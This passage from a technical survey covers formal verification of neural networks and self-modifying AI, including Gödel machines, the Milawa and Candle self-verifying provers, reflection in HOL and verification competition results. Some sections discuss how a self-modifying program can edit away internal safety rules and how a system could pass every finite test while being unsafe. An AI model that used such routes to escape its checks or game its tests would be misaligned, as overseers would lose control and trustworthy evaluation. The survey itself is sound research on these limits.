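Researchers have looked for restrictions that would make verification easy. Limiting the number of inputs helps if the network is also shallow. Fifty ReLUs in a single layer that takes two inputs divide the plane into at most 1,276 regions, so most of the 10¹⁵ patterns never occur. Depth removes this advantage, because two ReLUs can fold an interval in half, and 50 such folds in a row give a function of one input with 2⁵⁰ straight pieces. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves that verification is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even for networks with a single input and a single output. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) also finds that verification is hard when the number of inputs is constant.

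Verification is also hard for networks with narrow layers. Bournez and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete for ReLU networks with four units per layer. For smooth alternatives to the ReLU, such as tanh, they note that it is uncertain whether exact verification is decidable. They therefore allow a small tolerance in the answer, and the problem is then NP-complete with six units per layer.

Soltanalian asked whether the hard cases depend on carefully chosen weights that a little random noise would spoil. In this setup, an adversary designs a network, and then every weight receives random noise with a typical size of 1/2,048. Unless randomized algorithms can solve every NP problem quickly, no exact verifier is fast on average over the noise for every network the adversary might choose. The proof uses logic puzzles in which either some assignment satisfies every clause or every assignment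 leaves at least a tenth of the clauses unsatisfied. The gap between these two cases and the total effect of the noise both grow in proportion to the number of clauses, but the gap stays larger. With 64 clauses, the noise has less than a 0.04% chance of changing the right answer.

A self-modifying system might try to avoid a new proof for every gradient step by proving a property once for all weights close to the present ones. In a network without ReLUs, verification with fixed weights is easy because the network multiplies its input by one weight after another, which makes the output a linear function of the input. If the weights can vary too, the output contains terms such as w₁w₂x, a product of three unknowns. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that verification then becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities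 has a solution in real numbers. That problem is at least as hard as any in NP, and verification remains this hard even when the weights can vary only within very small ranges.

All these theorems concern the worst case. They show that any verifier will probably be slow on some networks, but those networks may be very different from the ones people train. Soltanalian says that the noise theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Katz and colleagues, who proved the NP-completeness result, also proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Such a network has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ on-off patterns, too many for the verifier to have checked one by one. Developers could also train networks to be easy to verify. But no theorem guarantees that trained networks are easy to verify, so the only way to learn how well verifiers work on them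 is to test them.

### Modules and invariants

People can prove things about large programs because programmers organize them for human readers, dividing them into modules that each have a stated job. If a sorting routine has a proof that its output is always in order, proofs about any code that uses the routine can rely on that fact, regardless of how the routine sorts. Someone who rewrites the routine only has to prove that fact again. Inside a module, the programmer can usually supply the loop invariants, having written the loops with them in mind.

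Training a network does not produce statements of how its units relate, which a proof about the network may need. For example, a network with two ReLUs can take an input x between −1 and 1, compute a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and output a + b. The output is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. But a and b can each reach 1, so a proof that considers the units separately can show only that the output is at most 2. That proof lacks the fact that a and b are never both positive, which a programmer who had written this function would know. In a large trained network, similar useful relations may hold among thousands of units, but nobody has stated them, so researchers have to look for them after training.

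A unit's position in its layer doesn't indicate what the unit does. A layer of 50 units can be arranged in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orders, and the network computes the same function in all of them as long as each unit keeps its connections. Training could have produced any of these orders. *DeepSafe* (2017) notes that traditional verification techniques often cannot handle neural networks directly, so researchers developed special ones.

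A proof about a network's formula may not apply to the network as a computer runs it. Computers round numbers, so the order of operations can change the result. In the 16-bit format that many AI systems use for their weights, 256 + 1 rounds to 256. The sum (256 + 1) − 256 is therefore 0, while (256 − 256) + 1 is 1. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the system handles at once. A proof can allow for rounding error by leaving a margin. For example, if the exact output never exceeds 0.99 and the total rounding error never exceeds 0.005, the computed output stays below 1. Someone also has to prove the bound on rounding error, and over many layers that bound may be too loose to be useful.

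Rounding makes proofs more complicated, but it does not prevent a system from having an accurate description of itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that a model can describe itself only approximately, because its weights are numbers and not symbols, and that its errors will compound over repeated self-modifications. But stored weights are a finite string of bits, which a program can copy exactly. The program can also reproduce the model's calculations exactly if it fixes the order of operations.

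### What a known structure makes possible

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) shows how much knowing a rule's structure helps in proving what it outputs. The paper asks when an agent that learns from a teacher can be certain that it no longer needs the teacher. Suppose a hidden rule labels every whole number 0 or 1. The agent knows that the rule uses some of the number's last three binary digits and outputs 1 if an odd number of those digits are 1, but it doesn't know which digits the rule uses. It asks for the labels of 1, 2 and 4 (001, 010 and 100 in binary). Each of these numbers contains a single 1, so its label shows whether the rule uses that digit. The three labels are therefore enough to prove the correct label of every whole number.

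Three other questions might not be enough. If the agent asks about 3, 5 and 6 and gets the labels 0, 1 and 1, the rule could use the last two digits or only the third from the end. These two rules give the number 1 different labels. Lu proves in general that if the known structure has r independent features, r well-chosen questions are always enough, and no method can guarantee success with fewer.

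The agent in this example had the structure from the start. Lu also proves that no algorithm can extract it from arbitrary programs, even if there is only one feature. The proof uses a program that outputs 1 for the number n if a given computation halts within n steps, and 0 otherwise. An algorithm that could always tell whether such a program ever outputs 1 would solve the halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, this result applies to arbitrary programs with unlimited inputs. Lu points out that a language model with a limit on its computing steps is an ordinary computable function, so the theorem does not show that the model's structure is impossible to find.

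Lu's theorem places a similarly weak restriction on self-improvement. If an agent rewrites itself by computable steps, it can learn to decide only what was already computable from its information sources, even if it also rewrites its own improvement method. It can therefore never solve the halting problem, but Lu stresses that the theorem does not limit practical improvement, and the agent could still become a million times faster.

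### Can a system recognize improvement?

Zhang and colleagues prove that improvement is undecidable. They assign every program a utility that depends only on what it computes, and ask whether that utility reaches a given threshold. If some programs reach it and others don't, then by Rice's theorem no algorithm can answer correctly for every program. So any evaluator that always gives an answer will accept some programs that fall short or reject some that don't. A Gödel machine with sound axioms makes only the second kind of mistake. The theorem doesn't apply to systems that choose between networks of fixed size with finitely many inputs. As stated, it also doesn't cover rewrites that only make a program faster, since these don't change what it computes.

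The same paper proves that a self-modifying program of a certain type can reach any source code by some sequence of edits, so no safety rule inside its own code is permanently secure. However, the proof uses an evaluator that accepts every edit, and a machine that requires proofs might never make the same sequence of edits. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an unbreakable rule must be enforced from outside, in a place the program cannot write to. A fixed external checker meets that condition.

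### A claimed impossibility for self-modifying AI

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the most sweeping claim. Its central theorem is that no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and decide whether the next modification will preserve its safety status. The theorem assumes a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor, whose behaviour depends only on what the old program computes, not on how its code is written. A program that never answers counts as unsafe, and the rule must leave it unsafe. The rule must also make at least one safe program unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita infers that lasting certification is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes.

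The theorem is correct, but the inference fails because a question can be undecidable over all programs and still be easy for every program that a particular system will ever become. Suppose a program is safe if it always gives an answer, and each new version first runs the old version on the input 0. If the result is 0, the new version runs forever. Otherwise, it returns the old version's answer plus 1. This rule meets all the theorem's assumptions, since it makes a program that answers 0 to everything unsafe. But if the first program answers 1 to everything, its successors answer 2, 3, 4, and so on. The system changes what it computes at every step, yet a two-line proof shows that every version will always answer.

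The assumption about behaviour also excludes ordinary training. The network w₁w₂x computes the same function with weights (1, 1) as with weights (2, ½), but a gradient step on the same data with the same learning rate changes the product w₁w₂ by a different amount in each case, so the successors compute different functions.

Gumbau Mezquita concedes that an exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed finite system is safe, though it may take impossibly long. Gumbau Mezquita also says that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware, which follows from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. Designers who know which computer a system runs on do not need a guarantee that covers all hardware.

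Another theorem in the paper is more useful because it concerns tests. Suppose that the testers of version t try the inputs from 0 to t. Version t can answer all of these correctly and fail on every larger input, so every version passes its tests but none is safe. Gumbau Mezquita extends this to any verifier that checks only a finite sample of a system's behaviour, and argues that every verifier that finishes is limited in this way. But a proof is based on the code, so the proof about the array program covers arrays of every length even though the program is never run.

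In the paper, proof-carrying code is a way to contain an AI, but it also blocks safe actions whose proofs are too long. For neural networks, it may block many safe actions. How many depends on which proofs people and machines can find, so theorems about all programs cannot determine the number.

### Self-modification that destroys learnability

A system could also prove that each change raises its utility and still lose the ability to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, measure the range of models a learner can choose from by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the models can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "yes if x is above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1. They can label one point either way, but no such rule can label the lower of two points yes and the higher no. A larger VC dimension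 lets a learner fit more patterns, including accidental ones, so it needs more data before a good fit is evidence that it will do well on new inputs.

Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying learner keeps its guarantee of learning from enough data, whatever the data's distribution, if and only if one finite limit covers the VC dimension of every class of models it may adopt. They assume that examples are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution, and they analyse changes to one part of the system at a time. If the learner can always enlarge its class enough to fit its present data, and its utility function rewards a good fit and gives even a slight bonus for a larger class, every enlargement provably raises utility. The learner therefore keeps enlarging the class and loses the guarantee.

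The agent in this theorem needs to prove only an immediate gain in utility. A Gödel machine would have to compare all the consequences of the change with those of continuing to run its current code. If its utility function measured real future reward, losing the ability to learn would count against the change. The theorem is therefore a warning about short-sighted or badly chosen utility functions, which proof does not correct.

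On a computer with fixed memory, the VC dimension cannot grow forever, so the theorem's worst outcome cannot strictly occur. Wang and colleagues use a bound of c · W · log W for a ReLU network with W weights, where c is a constant. For a billion weights, W · log₂ W is about 30 billion, and a guarantee based on this bound would need a vast number of independent examples. Large networks often work well with far less data than such bounds require. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this objection and reply that the risk builds up over hundreds of modifications.

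The proposed remedy is to accept a change only if it lowers the error on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps the model class within a limit fixed in advance. In one simulation, this rule ended with a test loss of 0.350, compared with 0.409 for a learner that kept enlarging its class. The rule also limits how many changes a learner can make. For example, if the true error starts at 0.30, the lowest error possible within the limit is 0.10, and each change must lower the true error by at least 0.01, the learner can accept at most 20 changes before it needs more data and a higher limit.

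## Attempts to build a Gödel machine and to verify a prover with itself

Hand-written programs have the modules and invariants that trained networks lack, so they are the natural place to try proof-carrying self-modification. A member of Schmidhuber's group spent several years trying to build a Gödel machine and got as far as a platform for running one. Researchers in software verification got further with a narrower goal. They built theorem provers, which help people find proofs and then check them, and proved them correct. One of these provers replaces its own proof checker.

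### Sleight

Bas Steunebrink worked on the implementation at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, and published papers on it with Schmidhuber in 2011 and 2012. In the first, they drew on their experience of building a virtual machine (a program that imitates a computer) that could run self-referential code. They also described how different ways of searching for proofs lead to a family of possible Gödel machines.

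In 2013 Steunebrink explained the state of the project in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was collaborating on the project. The planned machine had a solver, a searcher and a scheduler to run the two side by side, and the searcher could rewrite all three. They were to run on Sleight, a system Steunebrink wrote for experiments with self-modifying code. A running Sleight program can read and change the virtual machine's internal records, including the function calls in progress and the value of every variable. Sleight also keeps code in variables, so a program can rewrite its own code.

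Earlier languages of this kind used a "reflective tower" of interpreters (programs that execute other programs), each running inside another one on the floor above. A program can climb a floor and change the rules it runs under. In theory the tower has no top, and Steunebrink objected that the meaning of the whole machine would then be circular or have no foundation. That would rule out a Gödel machine, which needs axioms that specify exactly what each instruction does. Sleight uses what Steunebrink called a "reflective bungalow", which has only one interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states. It climbs a floor by taking a state off the stack and running it, and goes down by putting the current state on the stack.

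Sleight also lets a machine decide when to inspect itself. It divides its work into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them, which gave about 50 million opportunities a second on an average desktop computer. Sleight normally pauses a process while it is being inspected. A program can also inspect a process that keeps running, even itself, but the inspection then changes the process. Proofs are harder in this case because automated reasoning usually assumes that its subject doesn't change.

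Steunebrink considered self-inspection at any time a solved technical problem. Sleight let a machine change itself at any moment, but the machine could not yet prove that a change was worth making. A searcher needs Sleight's operational semantics, the exact rules for what its instructions do, as axioms before it can prove anything about a rewrite. The next task was therefore to encode those rules in a program that Sleight itself could run. Steunebrink did not know how well existing provers would cope with running code that contained the prover itself and had limited resources, and saw Löb's theorem as a possible further hurdle.

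There appears to be no published report of this machine, or any other Gödel machine, proving a target theorem and carrying out the rewrite. In 2013, Steunebrink was not optimistic that someone could program an "ultimate algorithm" and wait for results. As a hedge, he was also working on AERA, a system meant to grow from a small initial program, and he expected people to need to test and correct such systems as they grew. A 2022 paper by Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel concerns a different design, Holon, which uses category theory to reason about a system from the properties of its parts.

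In *Can Machines Design?*, Hein and Condat proposed a Gödel machine that would design complex hardware and software and improve its own design methods. They had not implemented it, and they repeated a warning from the AI researcher Laurent Orseau that a Gödel machine would need an extreme amount of computation for any reasonably complex practical task.

### A prover that replaces its own checker

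The working system closest to a Gödel machine is Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis built for the 2009 dissertation *A self-verifying theorem prover*. It starts with a simple checker, Level 1, which accepts only proofs that include every primitive step. These proofs are easy to check but extremely long, so Milawa's `switch` command can replace the current checker with a more powerful one that accepts shorter proofs.

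Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, describe what a user must prove before the switch. The "fidelity claim" is roughly:

for every x, if the new checker accepts x as a proof, then there is a p that Level 1 accepts as a proof of the same formula.

For example, Level 2 can go from "A or B" to "B or A" in one step. Level 1 has no such rule, but it has one called Cut, which combines "A or B" with "not A or C" to give "B or C". Level 1 also accepts "not A or A" without proof. With A in place of C, Cut combines "A or B" with "not A or A" to give "B or A". Davis wrote a small function that builds this longer proof and proved that the function always works. So whenever Level 2 uses the shortcut, a Level 1 proof exists, and nobody has to write it out.

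Level 2 has 26 such shortcuts. The proof of its fidelity claim takes up 1.7 gigabytes, and Level 1 checks it. Level 2 then checks the proof for Level 3, and so on up to Level 11, which can carry out whole sequences of Milawa's proof-finding methods as a single step. Davis and Myreen measured the effect on one moderately difficult theorem by building its proof at each level:

| Checker | Proof size (million memory cells) | Time to build | Time to check |
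|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Failed after using more than 25 gigabytes | – | – |
| Level 2 | 8,289 | 1.7 hours | 8.7 hours |
| Level 4 | 1,117 | 38 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Level 7 | 222 | 13 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Level 9 | 129 | 3 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Level 11 | 27 | 8 seconds | 3 minutes |

The gains vary from theorem to theorem, but here the proof shrank by a factor of about 300. In a 1995 review, the logician John Harrison found no evidence that this kind of self-extension ever makes an infeasible proof feasible. The failure at Level 1 suggests it sometimes does, at least on the computers Davis and Myreen used.

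Löb's theorem does not block the proof of fidelity, because the fidelity claim is about which formulas have proofs, not whether those formulas are true. Every checker must meet the same Level 1 standard, so ten replacements cannot gradually change it. But this also means that a new checker can never prove anything that Level 1 could not prove in principle.

The claim also doesn't cover whether a change is useful, which is the main concern of a Gödel machine. Davis and Myreen point out that a checker that rejected every proof would be safe to install, even though Milawa would then accept no new theorems. The project's website, Kookamara's *Milawa*, calls the system "self-verifying" because the finished prover helped to find the proofs that justify its own installation, but it had a great deal of human guidance. People chose the rules for each level after measuring which steps made the existing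 proofs so long, and they planned the proofs in another prover, ACL2.

### Proofs down to the machine code

The fidelity claims depend on Milawa's logic being sound and its software being correct. A consistent but unsound logic could prove that a Level 1 proof exists when there is none. Davis and Myreen therefore used a separate prover, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that its kernel (the 1,700-line core program that checks proofs and carries out `switch`) follows that logic, and that the computer executes the kernel correctly. HOL4 uses higher-order logic (HOL), which is stronger than Milawa's logic, so Gödel's second incompleteness theorem does not rule out the soundness proof.

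The computer's part was the hardest. Milawa is written in the programming language Lisp, and the software that runs such languages typically has 15 to 50 megabytes of source code. Davis and Myreen wrote a much simpler Lisp system, Jitawa, whose verified part consists of 8,200 machine instructions. Their final theorem is that Milawa never claims to prove a false statement when it runs on Jitawa. The theorem allows the program to stop with an error message at any point, so a program that always stopped immediately would also satisfy it. To rule this out, Davis and Myreen ran Milawa through all its levels, which took five days.

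The work uncovered two minor kernel bugs that many careful readers had missed, though neither seemed to make a false theorem provable. Davis and Myreen note that a sceptic could still doubt HOL4, their model of the processor, the physical hardware, the operating system and the definitions in the final theorem. Developing and verifying Milawa and Jitawa took about four person-years. The `switch` command cannot replace Jitawa or the part of the kernel that enforces the fidelity claim, whereas a Gödel machine could rewrite the corresponding parts of its own software.

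Harrison has since done something similar for HOL Light, a prover with a much stronger logic and a kernel of only about 400 lines. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, he used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of this kernel, without its mechanisms for adding definitions. Gödel's second theorem prevented a complete self-verification, so he proved ordinary HOL consistent using HOL with an extra axiom, and used ordinary HOL to prove the consistency of a version with one axiom removed.

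In 2015 Davis and Myreen regarded a full verification of HOL Light as an open challenge. Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar (2025), in *Candle*, report a complete verification of a HOL Light clone. They prove, again in HOL4, that every fact the machine-code program exports is valid in higher-order logic. Candle runs on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. An earlier soundness proof for HOL, part of the work that led to Candle, assumes that a suitable universe of sets exists. HOL cannot prove its own soundness without some such assumption.

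### Reflection in HOL

Milawa avoids the question of truth by requiring every new checker to accept only statements that the old checker could prove. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, addressed the question directly. They wanted a system that could conclude A from the fact that A has a proof, and could keep doing so through many self-replacements.

Fallenstein and Kumar worked with two copies of the logic. "Outer HOL" is the logic of the HOL4 prover, and "inner HOL" is a formal description of HOL inside it. An earlier theorem showed that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model, meaning every way of interpreting its symbols that satisfies its axioms. They wrote a program that builds one particular model, in which each inner symbol means the same as its outer counterpart. If inner HOL proves A, then A is true in this model, so A also holds in outer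 HOL. The model needs an extremely large infinite set, and outer HOL must assume that one exists. Inner HOL cannot use that assumption, so outer HOL is always one step stronger.

Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with a new version. If the replacement mechanism never changes, the designers need to show only once that its checker is correct. If a new version can change the mechanism, each version has to trust the proofs that its successors will accept.

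Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The first version installs v only if it has a proof that, for every t, if there are t large sets, each inside the next, then Safe(t, v). Suppose the designers want to show that the first version is safe for three updates, and they assume three such sets. Going from "has a proof" to "is true" uses one set, leaving two. Installing v is the first update, so v needs to be safe for only two more, and the two remaining sets are enough to show that it is. The proof about v can use the same argument for v's successor, starting with two sets and two updates.

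A chain of ever weaker axiom systems allows only a fixed number of updates. In this method, t can be any number, so every version can use the same rule and no update has to be the last. The designers must assume that t nested sets exist for every t, which follows from a stronger axiom that set theorists often study. The method covers safety over any finite number of updates but does not show that an update is an improvement.

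Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the logical part in about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proof. They left the self-modifying system and an extensible prover for future work. The prover would accept any new checker that had been proved sound, even one stronger than its predecessor.

### Why these proofs were possible

People wrote all these programs by hand, kept the critical parts short and often simplified them to make the proofs easier. Davis divided Milawa's proof methods into small functions and proved that each function's output has the form of a proof, proves the intended formula and uses only valid steps. Proofs about larger functions rely only on these three facts, so Davis could rewrite a small function without redoing those proofs.

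Correctness also has an exact, fixed meaning. A checker is correct if every formula it accepts follows from the axioms. This condition covers every possible input, so nobody has to estimate which inputs will arrive, the way the designers of the one-weight model did. It involves no human preferences and depends on nothing in the outside world except the computer that runs the checker.

The work is slow even under these conditions. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that CompCert, a verified C compiler, took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of proof code, and that seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. It calls human effort the lasting bottleneck. Better automated provers could remove much of that labour, but for learned weights they would still need a precise statement to prove and a way to break the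 proof into parts.

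## What neural-network verifiers can prove today

A neural-network verifier starts from a precise statement, often a short one, and tries to break the proof into parts by calculation, without a programmer's modules or invariants. Proofs about learned weights usually lack both a precise statement and a way to divide the proof. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the usual task as showing that, for a network Φ, a set X of inputs and a set S of unsafe outputs, Φ(x) lies outside S for every x in X. X might contain every picture that differs from one photograph of a cat by at most 1 in each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255. S would contain every output that ranks another label above "cat".

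The verifier may prove the property, find an input that violates it (a counterexample), or stop without an answer. A complete verifier always settles the question given enough time. Exact verification is NP-complete, so tools for large networks are usually sound (whatever they prove is true) but incomplete.

### From interval bounds to exact answers

A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show the main methods:

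f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x from 0 to 2

The function f rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. Suppose a verifier has to prove that f never exceeds 1.5.

The method that requires the least computation, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit can take. The first unit ranges from 0 to 2. The second receives x − 1, which ranges from −1 to 1, so its output ranges from 0 to 1. The result f therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2, which is true but too loose to prove the property. As in the absolute-value example, the method treats the units separately, so it ignores the fact that the first unit reaches 2 only when the second is at 1.

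Linear relaxation keeps some of that connection by enclosing each unit between two straight lines in x. The first unit is always on, so it equals x. The second switches on at x = 1. Over the whole range, its output is never above x/2 and never below a(x − 1), whichever slope a we choose between 0 and 1. This gives

x/2 ≤ f(x) ≤ x − a(x − 1)

With a = 0, the upper bound reaches 2. With a = ½ it reaches 1.5, which is just enough, and with a = 1 it is 1 everywhere. CROWN, a method from 2018, carries lines like these through all the layers of a network. Its successor, α-CROWN, searches for the best slopes by gradient ascent (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

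Some tools use zonotopes instead. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as the set of points you can reach from a centre by moving a limited distance along each of several fixed directions. Here x = 1 + e, with e between −1 and 1, and a standard zonotope for the second unit gives f = 0.75 + 0.5e − 0.25e′, where e′ also lies between −1 and 1 and represents the approximation error. This bounds f between 0 and 1.5.

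Relaxation alone cannot always prove a true bound. If x may range from −1 to 2, both units can be on or off, and the best straight lines show only that f is at most 4/3. To prove that f never exceeds 1.2, the verifier can split the range at x = 0. To the left of 0, both units are off and f is 0. To the right, the earlier calculation shows that f is at most 1. This method, called branch and bound, calculates bounds, discards the cases they settle, splits the rest and repeats. In the original problem, a split at x = 1 leaves two linear pieces, f = x and f = 1, and solving each one gives the true range, 0 to 1. In larger networks, a verifier can also split on whether a unit is on or off. Every split may double the number of cases, so tighter bounds save a lot of work.

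An exact solver can take over the whole search. For a ReLU with input z between l and u, where l is negative and u positive, the verifier adds a variable d that must be 0 or 1 and four conditions on the output y:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u · d, y ≤ z − l · (1 − d)

If d = 1, these conditions force y = z, and if d = 0, they force y = 0. Commercial mixed-integer solvers can then search for a violation. α,β-CROWN, a verifier built on these methods, relies mainly on branch and bound with linear relaxation and uses exact solving for smaller networks. NeuralSAT, another verifier, uses a technique from programs that solve logic puzzles. When a combination of on and off units leads to a contradiction, it records the conflict to avoid exploring that combination again.

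### What a weight update does to a proof

Suppose a training step changes the second output weight of the small network from −1 to −0.4. The new function is ReLU(x) − 0.4 · ReLU(x − 1), which equals 1.6 at x = 2, so the property is now false. The old proof is still correct for the old network, but it relied on f being 1 for every x above 1, and the new network computes 0.6x + 0.4 there. If the step had changed the weight to −0.6 instead, the maximum would be 1.4 and the property would still hold, but it would need a new proof.

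The verifier may be able to reuse some of its earlier work. The split at x = 1 divides the new network into linear pieces just as it divided the old one, so the verifier can keep its list of cases and recalculate only the bounds. IVAN, a tool that Shubham Ugare and colleagues published in 2023, does this for small updates such as rounding the weights. On average, it was 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The verifier still has to run after every update.

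A proof can also cover a range of weights. In the example, the maximum stays at or below 1.5 for every second output weight from −1 to −0.5, so one proof would cover every training step that changed only that weight and kept it within that range. The latest version of NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, can handle limited changes to weights. But a gradient step normally changes every weight, and the possible effects build up from layer to layer. If each layer could double a difference of 0.001, the bound after 20 layers would be over 1,000, and a verifier could prove almost nothing with it.

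### The verification competitions

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost, usually with one graphics card. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, which ranges from 20 seconds to about an hour. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2025 results.

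| Main track | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools ranked | 7 | 13 |
| Instances | 2,699 | 3,373 |
| First place | α,β-CROWN, 2,575 solved (95%) | α,β-CROWN, 3,164 solved (94%) |
| Second place | NeuralSAT, 2,437 (90%) | Vibecheck, 3,108 (92%) |
| Third place | PyRAT, 2,092 (78%) | PyRAT, 2,679 (79%) |

These percentages need some care. "Solved" includes disproved: 1,182 of the winner's 3,164 answers in 2026 were counterexamples. Nearly a third of that year's instances also came from a single benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have about 4,000 weights each. Without it, the winner's share falls to 91%. The benchmarks differ greatly in size and difficulty:

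| Benchmark (2026) | Weights per network | Property | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Aircraft collision warnings obey fixed rules | 2 minutes | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | All points in a box around a sentence and its rewordings get the same label | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small pixel changes leave the label the same | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
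| VGG-16 | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels leave the label the same | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small pixel changes leave the label the same | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

Other benchmarks test whether a controller keeps a drone stable, whether predictions for a power grid respect its physical limits, or whether a larger input always gives a larger output.

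Verifiers have quickly become faster on some of these problems. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, single properties took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. α,β-CROWN now settles many of those properties in about two seconds. It also solved all 100 instances of a benchmark that encodes logic puzzles with up to 100 variables as networks, so the worst-case theorems do not prevent success on puzzles of that size.

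A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers have about 1/2,000 as many weights as VGG-16 but were much harder to verify. One benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites a network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify, by making more of its units switch between on and off. Success rates also depend on which instances are chosen. The CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out images that plain CROWN could already verify, which lowers the success rate. Other instances are easy enough that SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that its author entered as a baseline, solved 46% of the main track.

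Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the second-placed tool of 2026, in two months with an AI coding system, Claude Code. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it in the main track. AI can evidently help people build verifiers faster, including ones that a self-improving system might one day use.

In both years, the organisers concluded that the best tools combined linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics cards. For future competitions, they want benchmarks that measure progress from year to year, less tuning of tools to particular benchmarks, and stricter tests of soundness. In 2026 they introduced a richer specification language that can describe properties of several networks at once. Most teams managed to use it, and the organisers hope it will encourage harder problems.

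### Networks that control machines

A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, covers neural networks used as controllers. A controller's output affects its next input, so the verifier has to alternate between the network and the equations of motion. It encloses all possible positions and speeds, calculates every command the network might output, and then encloses the states that could follow. Any overestimate in one step carries over into the next.

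*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four tools and 12 benchmarks. In one benchmark, a car must keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front starts to brake. All four tools proved this in under four seconds each for a controller with five layers of 20 neurons, but only for narrow ranges of starting speeds. Another benchmark, in which a drone must reach a given height and stay there, was harder. The tool CORA took 33 seconds, CROWN-Reach took almost an hour, and JuliaReach could not prove it for the full range of starting states.

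No tool has solved the spacecraft-docking benchmark, in which the speed limit depends on the distance to the target. The controller seems to work in simulations, but CORA's enclosure of the possible states grows too large to be useful. JuliaReach completed a proof when it halved the range of starting speeds. None of the controllers has more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers.

The verdict can also depend on how the designers describe the machine. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into a target range in time. The fourth, immrax, found a violation with the same network weights, because it models the network as reacting continuously, whereas the benchmark has it react every 0.05 seconds. This is a small example of the problem of choosing true axioms.

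### Transformers and language models

Current language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to set how much each part of the input influences the others. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so good straight-line bounds are harder to find than for ReLUs.

The competition's vision transformers are heavily simplified. They have two or three layers, and their designers replaced layer normalization, a standard component, with one that is easier to verify. They sort test pictures into ten categories and get only about 60% right. α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 properties in 2025 and 123 in 2026, so there was no clear progress on this benchmark.

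In 2026, a tool called ACT reported that it had proved all 200. Nobody produced a counterexample, so it received full points. The lack of counterexamples is weak evidence that the proofs are correct, because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the pictures for which a standard attack finds one. They warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. On other benchmarks, the organisers marked ten of ACT's answers as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample.

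For language models, researchers have formal results about individual components. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes findings about how a model distributes its attention on one input and tries to prove that they hold for all sufficiently similar inputs. The largest model for which it gives detailed first-layer results is GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. The method certifies bounds on attention in the first two of GPT-2's 12 layers for five sample inputs, taking about a second per sample in the first layer. In that layer, CROWN gave worse results than simple interval bounds, although it had done better on small models, so a method's ranking on small networks may not carry over to larger ones. Bounds on attention in early layers also don't prove what the model will finally write.

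The largest network in the competition's main track, VGG-16, has 138 million weights. A language model with 70 billion weights is about 500 times as large, and Kimi K2, an open-weight model released in 2025, has about a trillion, over 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. VGG-16 runs once per picture, whereas a language model runs once for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes, and each token becomes part of its next input. A long answer is therefore more like the drone's flight than the classification of one picture.

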